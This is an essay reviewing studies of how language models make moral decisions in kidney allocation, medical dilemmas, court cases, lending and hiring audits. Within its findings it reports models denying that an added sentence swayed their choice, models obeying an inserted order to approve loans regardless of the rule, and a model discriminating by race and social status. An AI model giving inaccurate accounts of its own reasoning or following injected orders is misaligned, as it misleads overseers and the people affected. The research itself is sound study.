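People and models agreed almost exactly about responsibility for the habit. On the next two statements, models that reasoned first matched people's ratings, while the others gave somewhat lower ones. When the patient had stopped the habit, ratings of responsibility for it barely changed, but ratings of responsibility for missing the transplant fell by 0.79 points among people and 0.89 among models.

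The models chose a random draw far more often than people did. Of the people, 67.6% gave the kidney to Patient A, 3.2% gave it to Patient B, and the rest chose a random draw. The models chose a random draw in 82.6% of trials overall. Reasoning models gave the kidney to Patient A in 9.4% of trials, and the other models did so in 24.7%.

Blaming Patient B less probably doesn't fully explain the models' choices. In the second set of cases, the models rated Patient B's responsibility for the kidney failure at 3.89 on average, compared with 5.17 for people, but the models' average includes patients who could not have known the risk. When Patient B knew the risk, the models' rating was 5.07, close to people's. They still chose Patient A in only 24.2% of those trials and rated a decision based on the habit as unfair.

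Knowledge of the risk affected the models' answers much more than people's. When Patient B had no easy access to the information, the models' rating of responsibility for the kidney failure dropped from 5.07 to 2.08, and the share of choices for Patient A dropped from 24.2% to 7.5%. People's average ratings changed by at most 0.61 points on any statement. The models' answers were similar whether the patient had received false reassurance about the risk or had no information, and whether the false reassurance came from a person or an AI agent.

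These models were therefore flexible in at least one respect, because they took account of a circumstance that people largely ignored. But a model that lets chance decide nearly every time, and rates the alternative as unfair, is in effect applying a fixed rule of equal chances, so its random draws are not a sign of doubt.

Reasoning for longer did not bring the models' choices closer to people's. In the seven models tested both ways, it raised ratings of responsibility for the kidney failure by 0.36 points and for missing the transplant by 0.56, but it also raised the share of random draws from 81.5% to 88.0%. Hosseini and colleagues see this as evidence of a stable commitment to fair procedure. But two models produced most of the rise. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose Patient A in 1.7% of trials, down from 32.8%, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 46.1%, down from 58.9%. The other five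 models chose Patient A in about 5% of trials or fewer either way, which left little room for a further drop.

A few models behaved differently from the rest. Llama 4 Scout chose Patient A almost every time and never left the decision to chance, so its choices matched the majority's view but didn't reflect the large minority who disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern but gave the kidney to Patient B in about 20% of trials, which hardly any person did.

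The format of the experiment explains part of the uniformity. In the main experiment, each simulated participant answered many versions of the case in one conversation. When the researchers asked each question in a new conversation, the share of random draws fell from 83% to 64%. Changing the option's wording from "decide randomly" to "flip a coin" mattered less. Five retested models chose the first wording in 79.3% of answers and the second in 73.5%. When the option was "decline to choose", which does not give patients an equal chance, they still chose it in 59.1% of answers.

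The researchers also examined the explanations that five model configurations gave for their choices. In 279 trials, a model had rated Patient B highly responsible but still chose to leave the decision to chance. In 97% of these, the explanation mentioned Patient B's responsibility but gave fairness as the reason for setting it aside. This figure comes from a coarse keyword search, and a stated reason is not always the real reason for a choice. Still, the explanations make it unlikely that the models had overlooked Patient B's responsibility.

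The preference for chance also appeared in cases about lung cancer and hip replacement, for which there were no human answers to compare. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning was an exception, choosing chance in every kidney and lung trial but the non-smoker in 85% of hip trials. In the hip cases, smoking makes infection after surgery more likely but does not cause the illness. The infection risk gives a doctor a medical reason to consider smoking, and the model may have responded to that reason even though blame had not affected its choices in the kidney and lung cases.

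### Earlier models and the coin flip

*Who Gets the Kidney?*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers and John Dickerson, reported almost the opposite result. The models it tested, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, nearly always picked a patient. Newer models have replaced most of them, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the experiments show several ways a default can be rigid.

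In the first experiment, people and models chose between two patients in each of 14 pairs. The patients differed in age, number of dependents or how much they drank before their diagnosis. Each model judged every pair 60 times. Among people, 17.3% of choices went against the majority. Depending on the model, only 0.2% to 6.2% of choices went against the model's own usual answer.

This comparison is between many people and one model's repeated answers, and any one of those people might also have been consistent if asked repeatedly. The researchers reply that a hospital would use a single model for many patients, so it matters whether the model's answers vary as a population's would. The figures are therefore better evidence of how much variety in judgment patients would lose than of whether a model's answers vary less than a single doctor's.

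A second experiment compared eight patient profiles that combined age, drinking and general health. The 289 human respondents generally put age ahead of drinking, but they made exceptions, and might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had also had cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. This kind of ranking is called lexicographic because, as in alphabetical order, the second factor matters only when there is a tie on the first. No advantage on the second factor, however large, can make up for even a small disadvantage on the first.

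Even these strict orderings could depend on whether the models saw their earlier answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when they could see those answers, but put age first when the researchers removed them. A default that looks like a firm principle in one set-up can therefore change in another.

The models matched people's choices well when one patient had the advantage on every factor and more than 90% of people typically agreed. Where people were divided, most models often chose the patient favored by the minority. For example, people sometimes chose a patient with a record of serious crimes because that patient had children or drank less, but many models did not. The models also gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain, and less to time on the waiting list.

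When the researchers added the option to flip a coin, people used it across nearly all the pairs, but models rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, but much less than people did. Other ways of expressing indecision, such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", made little difference overall.

### Training models on human choices

The researchers then tried to correct the mismatch by fine-tuning four open models, which means training them further, on human decisions. The decisions came from 132 people, who had each judged 40 pairs of patients. The models were trained on 30 decisions from each person, 3,960 in all, and then predicted each person's other ten.

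Accuracy rose substantially after training. Qwen-3-14B did best, improving from 58.0% to 76.7% when the only options were the two patients, and from 45.2% to 65.8% when a coin flip was also allowed. The models also came to choose the lighter drinker about as often as people did. But a simple decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions fitted to the same data, reached 77.6% without a coin flip and 64.4% with one, so the language model's much wider knowledge gave it no clear advantage.

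Fine-tuning also taught the models to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they didn't flip one in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. Some of these mismatches were unavoidable, because a model trained on everyone's decisions can't predict which person will hesitate over a given pair. Still, a reviewer who relied on such a model to pick out difficult cases would miss most of those that people found difficult.

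Giving models examples of a person's decisions did not solve this problem. The researchers showed each model 20 of a person's decisions and asked it to predict the other 20. Most models improved little, and some got worse. When the choice was between the two patients, no model was right much more than 64% of the time, but a small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82.4%. The examples therefore contained much information about the person's moral views that the language models did not use.

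### Reconciling the two kidney studies

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the patients differed. In the earlier cases, the differences were in age, dependents or health, which many people consider relevant to who should get a kidney. In the later cases, the patients differed only in a past habit that no longer affected their prospects. On this account, models readily choose a patient when they have an acceptable reason to, but leave the choice to chance when the only reason is blame for a past habit.

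This is plausible but incomplete. Some of the earlier pairs differed only in how much the patients drank, and the models still chose the lighter drinker. The cases did not specify that both patients would do equally well, so a model could have treated heavy drinking as a medical risk. Only a direct test of cases with and without that assurance would show whether this happened. The studies also have only one model in common, Llama 3.3, so some of the contrast may come from changes between generations of models.

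Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, tested the chat version of GPT-5. The model had to choose between two patients for benefits such as a faster specialist appointment or a place in a home monitoring programme, and it was not allowed to leave the choice to chance. The instructions said that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit, but they differed in age, race, sex, appearance and social status. The researchers collected 30,618 choices on a single day in October 2025.

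If these details had made no difference, a patient would have had a 50% chance of being chosen once the order of presentation was averaged out. An Indigenous patient had an 80.7% chance against a white one, and a Black patient had a 66.3% chance. A patient with a high-status job, such as a banker or surgeon, had a 30.5% chance against someone in hourly service work. Major donors and friends of the hospital's leaders were also at a disadvantage, which is the reverse of the favouritism that research has documented in human healthcare.

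This is discrimination in the sense that race alone changed a patient's chances. Someone who gives priority to the worst off might defend parts of the pattern, but that wouldn't justify why unemployed patients did slightly worse than those in hourly service work, or why patients aged 90 did worse than those aged 60. The model also chose the patient listed first in 76.6% of cases, which no moral view supports. Gandhi and Balas acknowledge that forcing a choice probably enlarged these effects, because small details could act as tiebreakers. Their results come from one model and can't be compared directly with the kidney studies, but they suggest that removing the option of a random draw can turn a contestable value choice into discrimination.

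### Comparisons with doctors

Lay people do not usually make medical decisions, so doctors may be a better comparison. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 dilemmas to 25 American physicians and 12 models. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable courses of action that served different values. In one, the choice was whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will.

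Physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option was chosen by more than 70% of them. Each model answered every case ten times, and the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of cases. The correlation between a model's inconsistency and the physicians' disagreement averaged almost exactly zero, so a model's consistency on a case doesn't indicate whether physicians agree about it. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, the models still recommended one of the options about 99% of the time. Each physician answered only once, so the study can't show whether an individual doctor would have been less consistent than a model.

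The models' written explanations usually mentioned values on both sides before giving one recommendation. A doctor who read the whole answer would see some of the conflict between them, but a hospital system that recorded only the recommendation would omit it.

Chandak and colleagues also estimated how much weight each respondent gave to four values common in medical ethics: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), benefiting the patient, avoiding harm and justice. They scored each option +1 if it promoted a value, −1 if it violated the value and 0 if it did neither. They then looked for the weights w that best fitted each respondent's choices in this equation:

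log-odds of choosing option 1 = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

Each d is option 1's score on one of the values minus option 2's score. Someone who keeps choosing treatment against a patient's wishes, for example, gets a low weight on autonomy. The researchers converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

Eight of the 12 models fell within the range of most individual physicians. The other four, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy a share of 6.1% to 12.8%, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group. The exact shares are uncertain. When other physicians rescored the options, mostly the same models were closest to and furthest from the panel, but the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only two models. The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres.

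The study offers some reassurance about algorithmic monoculture, since the models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. But as Chandak and colleagues point out, a patient normally deals with whichever model the hospital has chosen. Patients can seek a second opinion from another doctor, but they would need access to another model to get a second opinion from AI.

Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, also found that individual models were largely consistent but differed from one another. They asked five models 60 yes-or-no questions about medical ethics, three times each. Depending on the model, all three answers were identical for 85% to 100% of the questions, while pairs of models agreed 79% of the time on average. The models' stated confidence was also high, averaging from 0.77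 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers set no correct answers, so these figures don't show which model was right.

Another study suggests that a model's priorities may depend on who is deciding. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 cases about rare diseases. All the models put justice first, and mostly took it to mean equal shares rather than priority for the patients in greatest need. They favoured justice when a committee was deciding, and moved toward the patient's benefit or wishes when the decision belonged to clinicians or patients. This shift may partly reflect the kind of case, because the researchers took the decision-maker's role from the text of each case, and committees tend to face questions about sharing resources.

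Studies of emergency triage are harder to interpret because triage involves both moral and factual judgments. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026) compared seven models' assessments with physicians' decisions for 39,375 patients at a university hospital. Agreement on urgency was moderate at best, and the models had the most difficulty judging severity. A model that rates a patient as more urgent than the physician did may have misread the symptoms, or it may treat a missed emergency as a worse mistake than the physician does. A measure of agreement can't distinguish these explanations, although the method Yamin and colleagues used to infer cut-offs could help.

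An earlier benchmark, *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark* (2025), found that every model except Mistral's did consistently better than random guessing on scenarios drawn from real triage. The paper concluded that models can make sound moral decisions in medicine. Beating random guessing is weak evidence for that, especially in cases where doctors disagree.

### Whether majority opinion is the right yardstick

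Two thirds of people gave the kidney to Patient A and most models did not. This difference does not show that the models were wrong, because many ethicists reject allocation by blame. They argue that doctors should respond to need, and that it is hard to judge fairly how much someone is to blame for an addiction or a poor diet. Hosseini and colleagues say that they aim to describe the difference without endorsing either side, and that there is no consensus that a patient's behaviour should affect allocation.

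People's answers also give less support to deciding by blame than their choices suggest. Their average rating of whether it would be unfair to decide by Patient B's habit was 3.90 on a scale from 1 to 7, almost exactly neutral. Nearly three in ten let chance decide, as most models did. If blame justifies choosing Patient A, it should matter whether Patient B could have known the risk, but this made little difference to people's answers. The models' answers were arguably more consistent with the idea of responsibility on this point than people's were.

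The models' leniency toward patients who lacked accurate health information most helps those from communities where that information is harder to get. Some people will see this as fair recognition of disadvantage, while others may object that what a patient once knew is irrelevant to who needs a kidney now.

The human samples in both kidney studies came mainly from Western, educated populations, and views about what people deserve vary between cultures. A hospital elsewhere that fine-tuned a model on these answers would be applying another population's views. Even within one country, a model trained to match the majority could behave like Llama 4 Scout, which almost always gave the answer most people prefer and never the one a large minority prefers.

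Doctors' opinions deserve more weight in some cases, because doctors know the medicine and owe duties to their patients. But doctors also disagree, and their expertise does not settle whether smokers deserve lower priority for scarce treatment. On contested questions like this, it may be more useful to compare a model's answer with the range of answers informed people give than with the majority's answer. An answer outside that range needs special justification, and one within it may still mislead if it leaves out the disagreement.

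A model that departs from majority opinion can cause practical problems even when its view is defensible. Hosseini and colleagues warn that a clinician who sees a model agree that a patient is responsible may expect its recommendation to reflect that judgment, and may not notice that the model has set it aside. A hospital could prevent this by deciding openly whether past habits count and telling the model what it decided. It could reasonably adopt a lottery between patients with equal prospects, but it should not assume that a model will apply this policy consistently by default, since the models chose a lottery 83% of the time in one format and 64% in another.

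## Experiments on legal rulings, fixed rules and changes of wording

Courts and lenders usually have rules to follow, unlike the respondents in the kidney experiments. A common complaint about rigid models is that they apply a rule to people its makers never had in mind. Several experiments test this by giving a model a rule and a person who deserves sympathy. Others change only the wording of the question, to see how fixed a model's moral answers are.

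### A war crimes appeal

One of the legal experiments began with human judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They adapted the real case of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief whom the trial court had convicted of aiding a Serb army that attacked Muslim civilians. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his support specifically toward the crimes.

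The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Half of the judges received an earlier decision holding that the prosecution did not have to prove specific direction, which favoured upholding the conviction, and the other half received one holding that it did, which favoured reversal. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Neither man's character was relevant to the legal question.

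The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rate at which they upheld the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention what kind of man the defendant was. Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the same appeal to 91 students at elite American law schools in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* By contrast, the students followed the law and showed little response to sympathy.

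In *Judge AI*, first circulated in January 2025, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, much as the students had, and a check with many other models largely confirmed the result. Legal scholars call this formalism, or deciding by the rule as written without weighing sympathy or consequences. Legal realists, by contrast, hold that judges also respond to policy, ideology and common morality, whatever they write in their opinions.

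Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it outright to consider sympathy. Neither approach worked. In their summary of the work in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they report that GPT-4o's answers sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

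In the triage experiments by Yamin and colleagues, by contrast, explicit instructions moved most models in the intended direction. One possible reason is that an instruction to treat a missed emergency as ten times worse than an unnecessary referral gives a model a number to apply. An instruction to consider sympathy does not specify how much weight to give it, or how it should affect a question about the elements of a crime.

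The comparison with the judges has weaknesses. Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent as weak, so a judge who discounted it was not clearly defying the law. Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions of the case. And because Horvat was a Croat and Vuković a Serb, the judges may have treated them differently because of prejudice about nationality as well as remorse. The experiment can't separate such prejudice, which would be discrimination, from giving weight to remorse, which would be a contestable value choice.

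### A car accident and two states' laws

Critics also objected that an international war crimes appeal is far from a judge's ordinary work. Posner and Saran (2026) responded in *Silicon Formalism* by using a more routine dispute, which Klerman and Spamann (2022) had given to 61 federal judges for *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*.

In this invented case, Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a car that her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. Her damages for pain and suffering come to $750,000. Kansas law would cap them at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

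Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, which leaves more to the judge than a rule does. It calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, and the researchers designed the materials so that this would be the state where both friends live. If the accident happens in Kansas and both friends live in Nebraska, a Wyoming court should apply Kansas law and award $250,000, while a South Dakota court should apply Nebraska law and award $750,000.

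Klerman and Spamann varied the court, the place of the accident and which of the two friends deserved more sympathy, using details such as whether a party was a paramedic or a drug dealer. Kansas law was correct in four of the eight resulting versions of the case, and Nebraska law in the other four.

GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the correct law every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Only some older models without extended reasoning did worse than the judges, and only slightly. Sympathy had no detectable effect on GPT-5 or, in this experiment, on the judges.

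A rate of 52% is consistent with guessing, and Posner and Saran describe the judges' rulings as seeming rather random. It is also consistent with judges having firm but differing views about compensation. A judge who dislikes limits on damages and always chose Nebraska law would be correct in exactly half of the versions, as would a judge who always chose Kansas law.

The experiment also can't show whether a rule constrains judges more than a standard does, because the two courts' laws differed in content as well as form. And a judge who chose the other state under South Dakota's standard may have been using discretion it allows.

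### Departure from the rule as error and as judgment

Klerman and Spamann count any departure from the law as an error. There is a good case for doing so in the war crimes appeal, where two defendants whose conduct was identical had different prospects because one was more likeable. Nothing in the judges' written reasons indicated this, and a defendant has no way to challenge an influence that the judge leaves out. In the accident case, Posner has said that some judges made factual or legal mistakes, which can't be defended as wise discretion.

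In their 2025 working paper, Posner and Saran argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because human judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad moral or social outcome, and because they differ from one another in judicial philosophy. Norton, a bankruptcy judge, and Rapoport, a law professor, quote this passage in a published conversation. Posner and Saran add that GPT-4o decided much as students do, and that few people think students make better judges than professionals.

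The comparison with students is weaker than it looks, because people prefer experienced judges for many reasons, including their skill with evidence and procedure. Students could lack all those strengths and still be better at applying one precedent to one set of facts.

The results give only limited support to the view that the judges were exercising good judgment. It is hard to see why remorse should affect whether a man's support for an army was a crime, even if it may be a reason for a lighter sentence. In the accident case, leniency toward a sympathetic party would have been easy to understand, but the judges' departures from the law were unrelated to which party was sympathetic. If the judges were trying to be fair to the individuals, it is unclear which facts about them they were responding to.

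*Silicon Formalism* repeats two possible explanations from the earlier study for why models behave as they do: developers may have trained them to respect the rule of law, or the models may have absorbed what the researchers call the "official story", in which judges follow the law and don't make it. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, develops the second. Published opinions give the formal reasons for a ruling but mostly leave out the motives and institutional pressures behind it, so a model that learns from them would follow the rules more strictly than judges themselves do. Such a model could endanger the rule of law if the law depends on occasional departures from the rules to develop and to keep public support.

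Judge Norton describes a position between the two readings. When binding law requires a bad result, she follows the law ("hold my nose and do it"), but she may add a footnote saying she dislikes the outcome or urge the higher court to reconsider. She also warns lawyers that they may regret asking for a ruling and suggests that they settle. Her decision is as formalist as GPT-5's, but it isn't fully rigid, because she shows her doubt to people with the authority to change the rule.

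Whether formalism harms anyone depends on the rule. A perfect formalist applying Fannie Mae's waiting periods would grant the woman in the mortgage example the three-year exception if she could document the layoff. The same formalist would refuse her if the lender had a flat seven-year rule.

### Hardship stories and a credit-score minimum

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested formalism in lending, medicine and education, using a larger set of decisions than the legal studies did. They wrote nine cases, such as a loan application, an emergency triage decision and an appeal against a grade, in which a stated rule and the facts determined the correct answer. They tested whether a moving story would change eight models' answers.

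In one case, a homeowner with a credit score of 672 asks to refinance a mortgage, but the lender requires at least 680. One version of the prompt adds a vivid account of insecure housing and personal danger. Another adds a passage of about the same length on an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden, to rule out an effect of length alone. The correct answer in both versions is refusal, because the score is still too low. In a third version the score is 700, so the correct answer is approval.

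Across all cases, models approved 0.1 percentage points less often with a hardship story than with a neutral passage, with an uncertainty range from 1.7 points less to 1.4 points more. The most emotional stories had no more effect than the mildest. The effect was close to zero in each field, with approvals rising 0.3 points in finance and falling 0.5 in education and 0.8 in medicine.

Chun and Elkins express the overall effect as a Cohen's h of 0.003. This is a standard measure of the distance between two proportions:

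h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates with and without the hardship story, and the researchers report only the size of the difference, not its direction. An h of 0.003 would change an approval rate of 50% to 50.15%. The researchers cite effects of 0.3 to 0.8 in studies of people, which would raise it to between about 65% and 86%.

No people took this test, so the claim that models are about a hundred times less susceptible rests on a comparison of different tasks. The closest human evidence that Chun and Elkins cite comes from 48 studies in which judges told jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence. Those studies found effects of roughly 0.30 to 0.45.

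When the researchers changed the decisive fact, as in the version with a score of 700, the models reached the new correct answer 97% to 100% of the time in four of the financial and medical cases, so they were not simply repeating one answer. They did much worse in two grade appeals, at 44% and 55%, where the rule left more room for interpretation and they had to judge whether a student's documentation was good enough.

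In the main experiment, the prompt told the models that personal hardship was inadmissible, so the experiment tested obedience more than a moral default. Chun and Elkins therefore removed the instruction, and the effect of the hardship story remained negligible. In another variant, they placed the story among the facts of the case, as a statement by the applicant. Favourable decisions rose by 2.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. But when they inserted a direct order to approve regardless, seven of the eight models obeyed.

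The experiment's findings are also limited because the researchers designed the stories to contain no facts relevant to the decision. Real hardship stories often do contain such facts. An applicant might write, "I lost my job in March, missed two card payments and started a new job in June." This is partly a plea, but it also explains why the applicant missed the payments, how long the trouble lasted and when it ended. A lender could use these facts to predict repayment. They could count for the applicant, because the problem was brief, or against, because the new job is recent.

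If the lender's only rule is a minimum of 680, none of this matters. Under a rule like Fannie Mae's exception for extenuating circumstances, the lender has to consider the cause of the trouble. A model that dismissed the whole statement as emotional would then misapply the lender's own rule, and the refusal would be an error as well as a hardship. Chun and Elkins did not test this. When they added five immigration cases, they found a rise of only 0.8 points in favourable decisions, but they had excluded rules with many waivers because an emotional story could change the legal analysis there. The excluded rules are the ones most like the rule that could help the woman in the mortgage example.

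The near-zero effect is therefore good evidence that a sad story alone won't make a model ignore a numerical minimum. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model can identify the relevant facts in a story. It also doesn't show that 680 is the right minimum. The lender chose that number, and an applicant eight points short can object to it even if the model applies it correctly.

### Negation and added sentences

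The same two researchers found much less stability when they took the rule away. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, such as whether a hospital should override a patient's refusal of treatment. They asked each question 30 times in each of four wordings. The model had to agree or disagree with one prompt proposing that the people involved should take the action, and with another proposing that they should not. A model that agrees that the hospital should override the refusal ought to disagree that the hospital should not.

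Four small open models agreed with the "should" version 24% of the time and with the "should not" version 23% of the time. They rejected each of these opposite proposals about three times in four, so their answers reflected a tendency to disagree more than any view about the action.

A person could sensibly reject both proposals because they think an action is allowed but not required. Elkins and Chun checked for this by having people classify a sample of the answers, and only one of 198 expressed such a view. The check also showed that simply counting agreements and disagreements overstates by 38% how often models endorse an action. In 13% of the classified answers, the model's reasons contradicted its verdict.

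A longer negated wording that also included the goal of the action raised the small models' apparent endorsement to 100%. That wording changed more than the word "not", so the increase can't be attributed to negation alone. Most of the commercial models were more stable, though several still shifted substantially. Agreement between models also fell, from 73% with the plain "should" wording to 59% with the plain negation. Two organisations that use different models could therefore find that the models mostly agree or often disagree, depending on how they phrase the question.

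Elkins and Chun measure instability as the gap between a model's highest and lowest rates of endorsement across the wordings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average gap was 0.63 to 0.65 for dilemmas in finance and business and 0.36 for medical ones, though this difference is tentative because each field had only two dilemmas. Removing the randomness from the models' answers did not reduce the instability, so a lender could not eliminate it by asking repeatedly and averaging the answers. Extended reasoning reduced it, by 57% for Grok 4.1, but even the best reasoning models remained sensitive to the more complex negation.

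Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, added text, usually one sentence, to otherwise unchanged questions. They tested five families of models on three sets of choices. In one set, the model chose which of two groups of people to save from death. The other two sets came from a test of social stereotypes and from everyday dilemmas. For each choice, the researchers compared the plain question with two matching versions, one pushing toward each option. For example, they told the model that people in a survey preferred a particular group, or that the user would be really happy if the model favoured it.

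On average, the additions changed the rate at which a model chose an option by 15.0 percentage points in the life-saving choices, 17.7 in the stereotype test and 12.3 in the everyday dilemmas. Repeating the plain question changed the rate by only 1.1 to 2.5 points. In an extreme case from the stereotype test, a DeepSeek model without extended reasoning chose one age group over another 47% of the time. Adding a sentence claiming that a helpful and thoughtful assistant would favour a particular group changed the rate to 2% or 95%, depending on the group named.

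Some additions had the opposite of their intended effect. When a DeepSeek model with extended reasoning had to choose between saving five young people and six old people, it normally saved the six old people. An addition meant to favor the old led it to save the young in six of eight trials. Such reversals made up 17.7% of the statistically significant effects in the life-saving choices and 10.5% in the stereotype test, but almost none in the everyday dilemmas. They were especially common for GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning.

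These tendencies often didn't show in answers to the plain question. In 44% of the life-saving conditions where a model had shown no clear preference, it was easier to push the model one way than the other. Questioning the model afterwards was a poor way to find out what had happened. In 78% of the reversals that the researchers followed up, the model correctly identified the added sentence but denied that it had affected the choice.

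Extended reasoning weakened the effect of emotional appeals and of the user's stated preference, but strengthened the effect of worked examples in the life-saving choices and the stereotype test. An organisation that puts a few past decisions into the prompt to show the model what it wants could therefore shift the moral default more than it intends, particularly if those decisions favour one group.

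These experiments used dilemmas and forced choices, and Elkins and Chun note that the experiments did not test whether a model follows operating instructions. The results don't contradict the finding on hardship stories. In the refinance case, the model could compare 672 with 680, and the story gave it no reason to get the comparison wrong. A dilemma about overriding a patient's refusal has no such comparison, so the wording has more room to affect the answer.

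### How a model can be rigid and unstable at once

A model can be sensitive to circumstances without being sensitive to wording, and vice versa. For example, a lender might use two wordings of a question to ask a model about two applicants with the same credit record. One applicant lost a home to foreclosure after a layoff, and the other after reckless borrowing.

| Cause of the foreclosure | "Should the lender approve this loan?" | "Should the lender refuse this loan?" |
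|---|---|---|
| Layoff | Refuse | Approve |
| Reckless borrowing | Refuse | Approve |

The model is rigid because the cause of the foreclosure makes no difference in either column. It is also unstable, since changing the wording reverses the decision in both rows. Neither fault corrects the other. The applicant who was laid off gets a loan under the second wording, but only because the wording changed.

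A lender would probably write one prompt and use it for everyone, so its records would contain only one column of the table and look perfectly consistent. Repeating each question wouldn't reveal the problem either. The models that Chandak and colleagues tested on medical dilemmas were highly consistent, but each repetition used the same wording. The model's apparent moral default may come from the combination of the model and a particular prompt, and the person who wrote the prompt may have settled a moral question without noticing.

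Courts are harder to standardise because the parties write much of what a judge reads. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) describes an experiment, conducted with the computer scientist David Lillis, on appeals that had divided real judges in Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States. Four language models of varying quality wrote arguments for each side, and 20 models or model set-ups acted as judges. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random and ran the procedure 24,000 times. If the quality of advocacy had made no difference, each advocate would have won about half the time. In a typical pairing, the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

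Some of this is desirable, since a judge ought to be open to a good argument. The experiment had no human judges for comparison, so it doesn't show that models are easier to persuade than people. But the strength of a case did not depend on which advocate presented it, and a large advantage for better advocates favours people who can afford them.

The contrast with GPT-5's perfect record in the accident case may come from the kind of question. Posner and Saran used disputes designed to have a correct answer, even under South Dakota's looser standard, while Suttle and Lillis chose appeals on which judges had disagreed. Older models could be inconsistent even when the wording was identical. *Silicon Formalism* cites research by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 decided invented legal disputes. When asked the same questions again, some models gave inconsistent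 answers to as many as half of them.

Questions of fact can leave similar room for irrelevant influences. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* (Sun, Zappala and colleagues) had GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet act as jurors in sexual assault cases, varying details such as the defendant's race and social status. The models were more consistent than human jurors and had a higher threshold for conviction, but according to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, they also mirrored some of the jurors' psychological biases. GPT-4o, which had been strictly formalist about the elements of a war crime, was therefore less impartial when it had to decide whether someone was guilty.

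## Audits of hiring and mortgage decisions using matched applicants

A matched-pair audit extends the vignette experiment to whole applications. The model judges pairs of applications that are identical except for one feature, such as the applicant's name, so a consistent difference in its decisions across many pairs must come from that feature. Comparing a lender's real Black and white applicants can't isolate race this way, because the two groups may also differ in debt or savings.

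Economists developed matched-applicant audits to test employers. As Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago in the early 2000s, and résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. An auditor can give the same language model both versions of a résumé, in the same words, thousands of times.

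Only the pairs with different answers carry information. Gao and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, judge 24,024 pairs of applicants. In 953 pairs it would have called back only the applicant with the white-sounding name, and in 443 only the one with the Black-sounding name. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether such an imbalance could be chance:

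χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

Here b and c are the two counts. If names made no difference, the disagreements would split roughly evenly between them, and χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, χ² is about 186.

The test shows that the name changed the answer, but not why. A name can suggest income, education or citizenship as well as race, and the model may have responded to any of them.

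### Mortgage applications from two kinds of neighbourhood

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) varied the neighbourhood instead of the name. They took real applications from California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas that lenders had refused in 2023. All were for homes in census tracts (small statistical areas) with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. For each application, the researchers wrote a second version that placed the home in a mostly white tract with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area.

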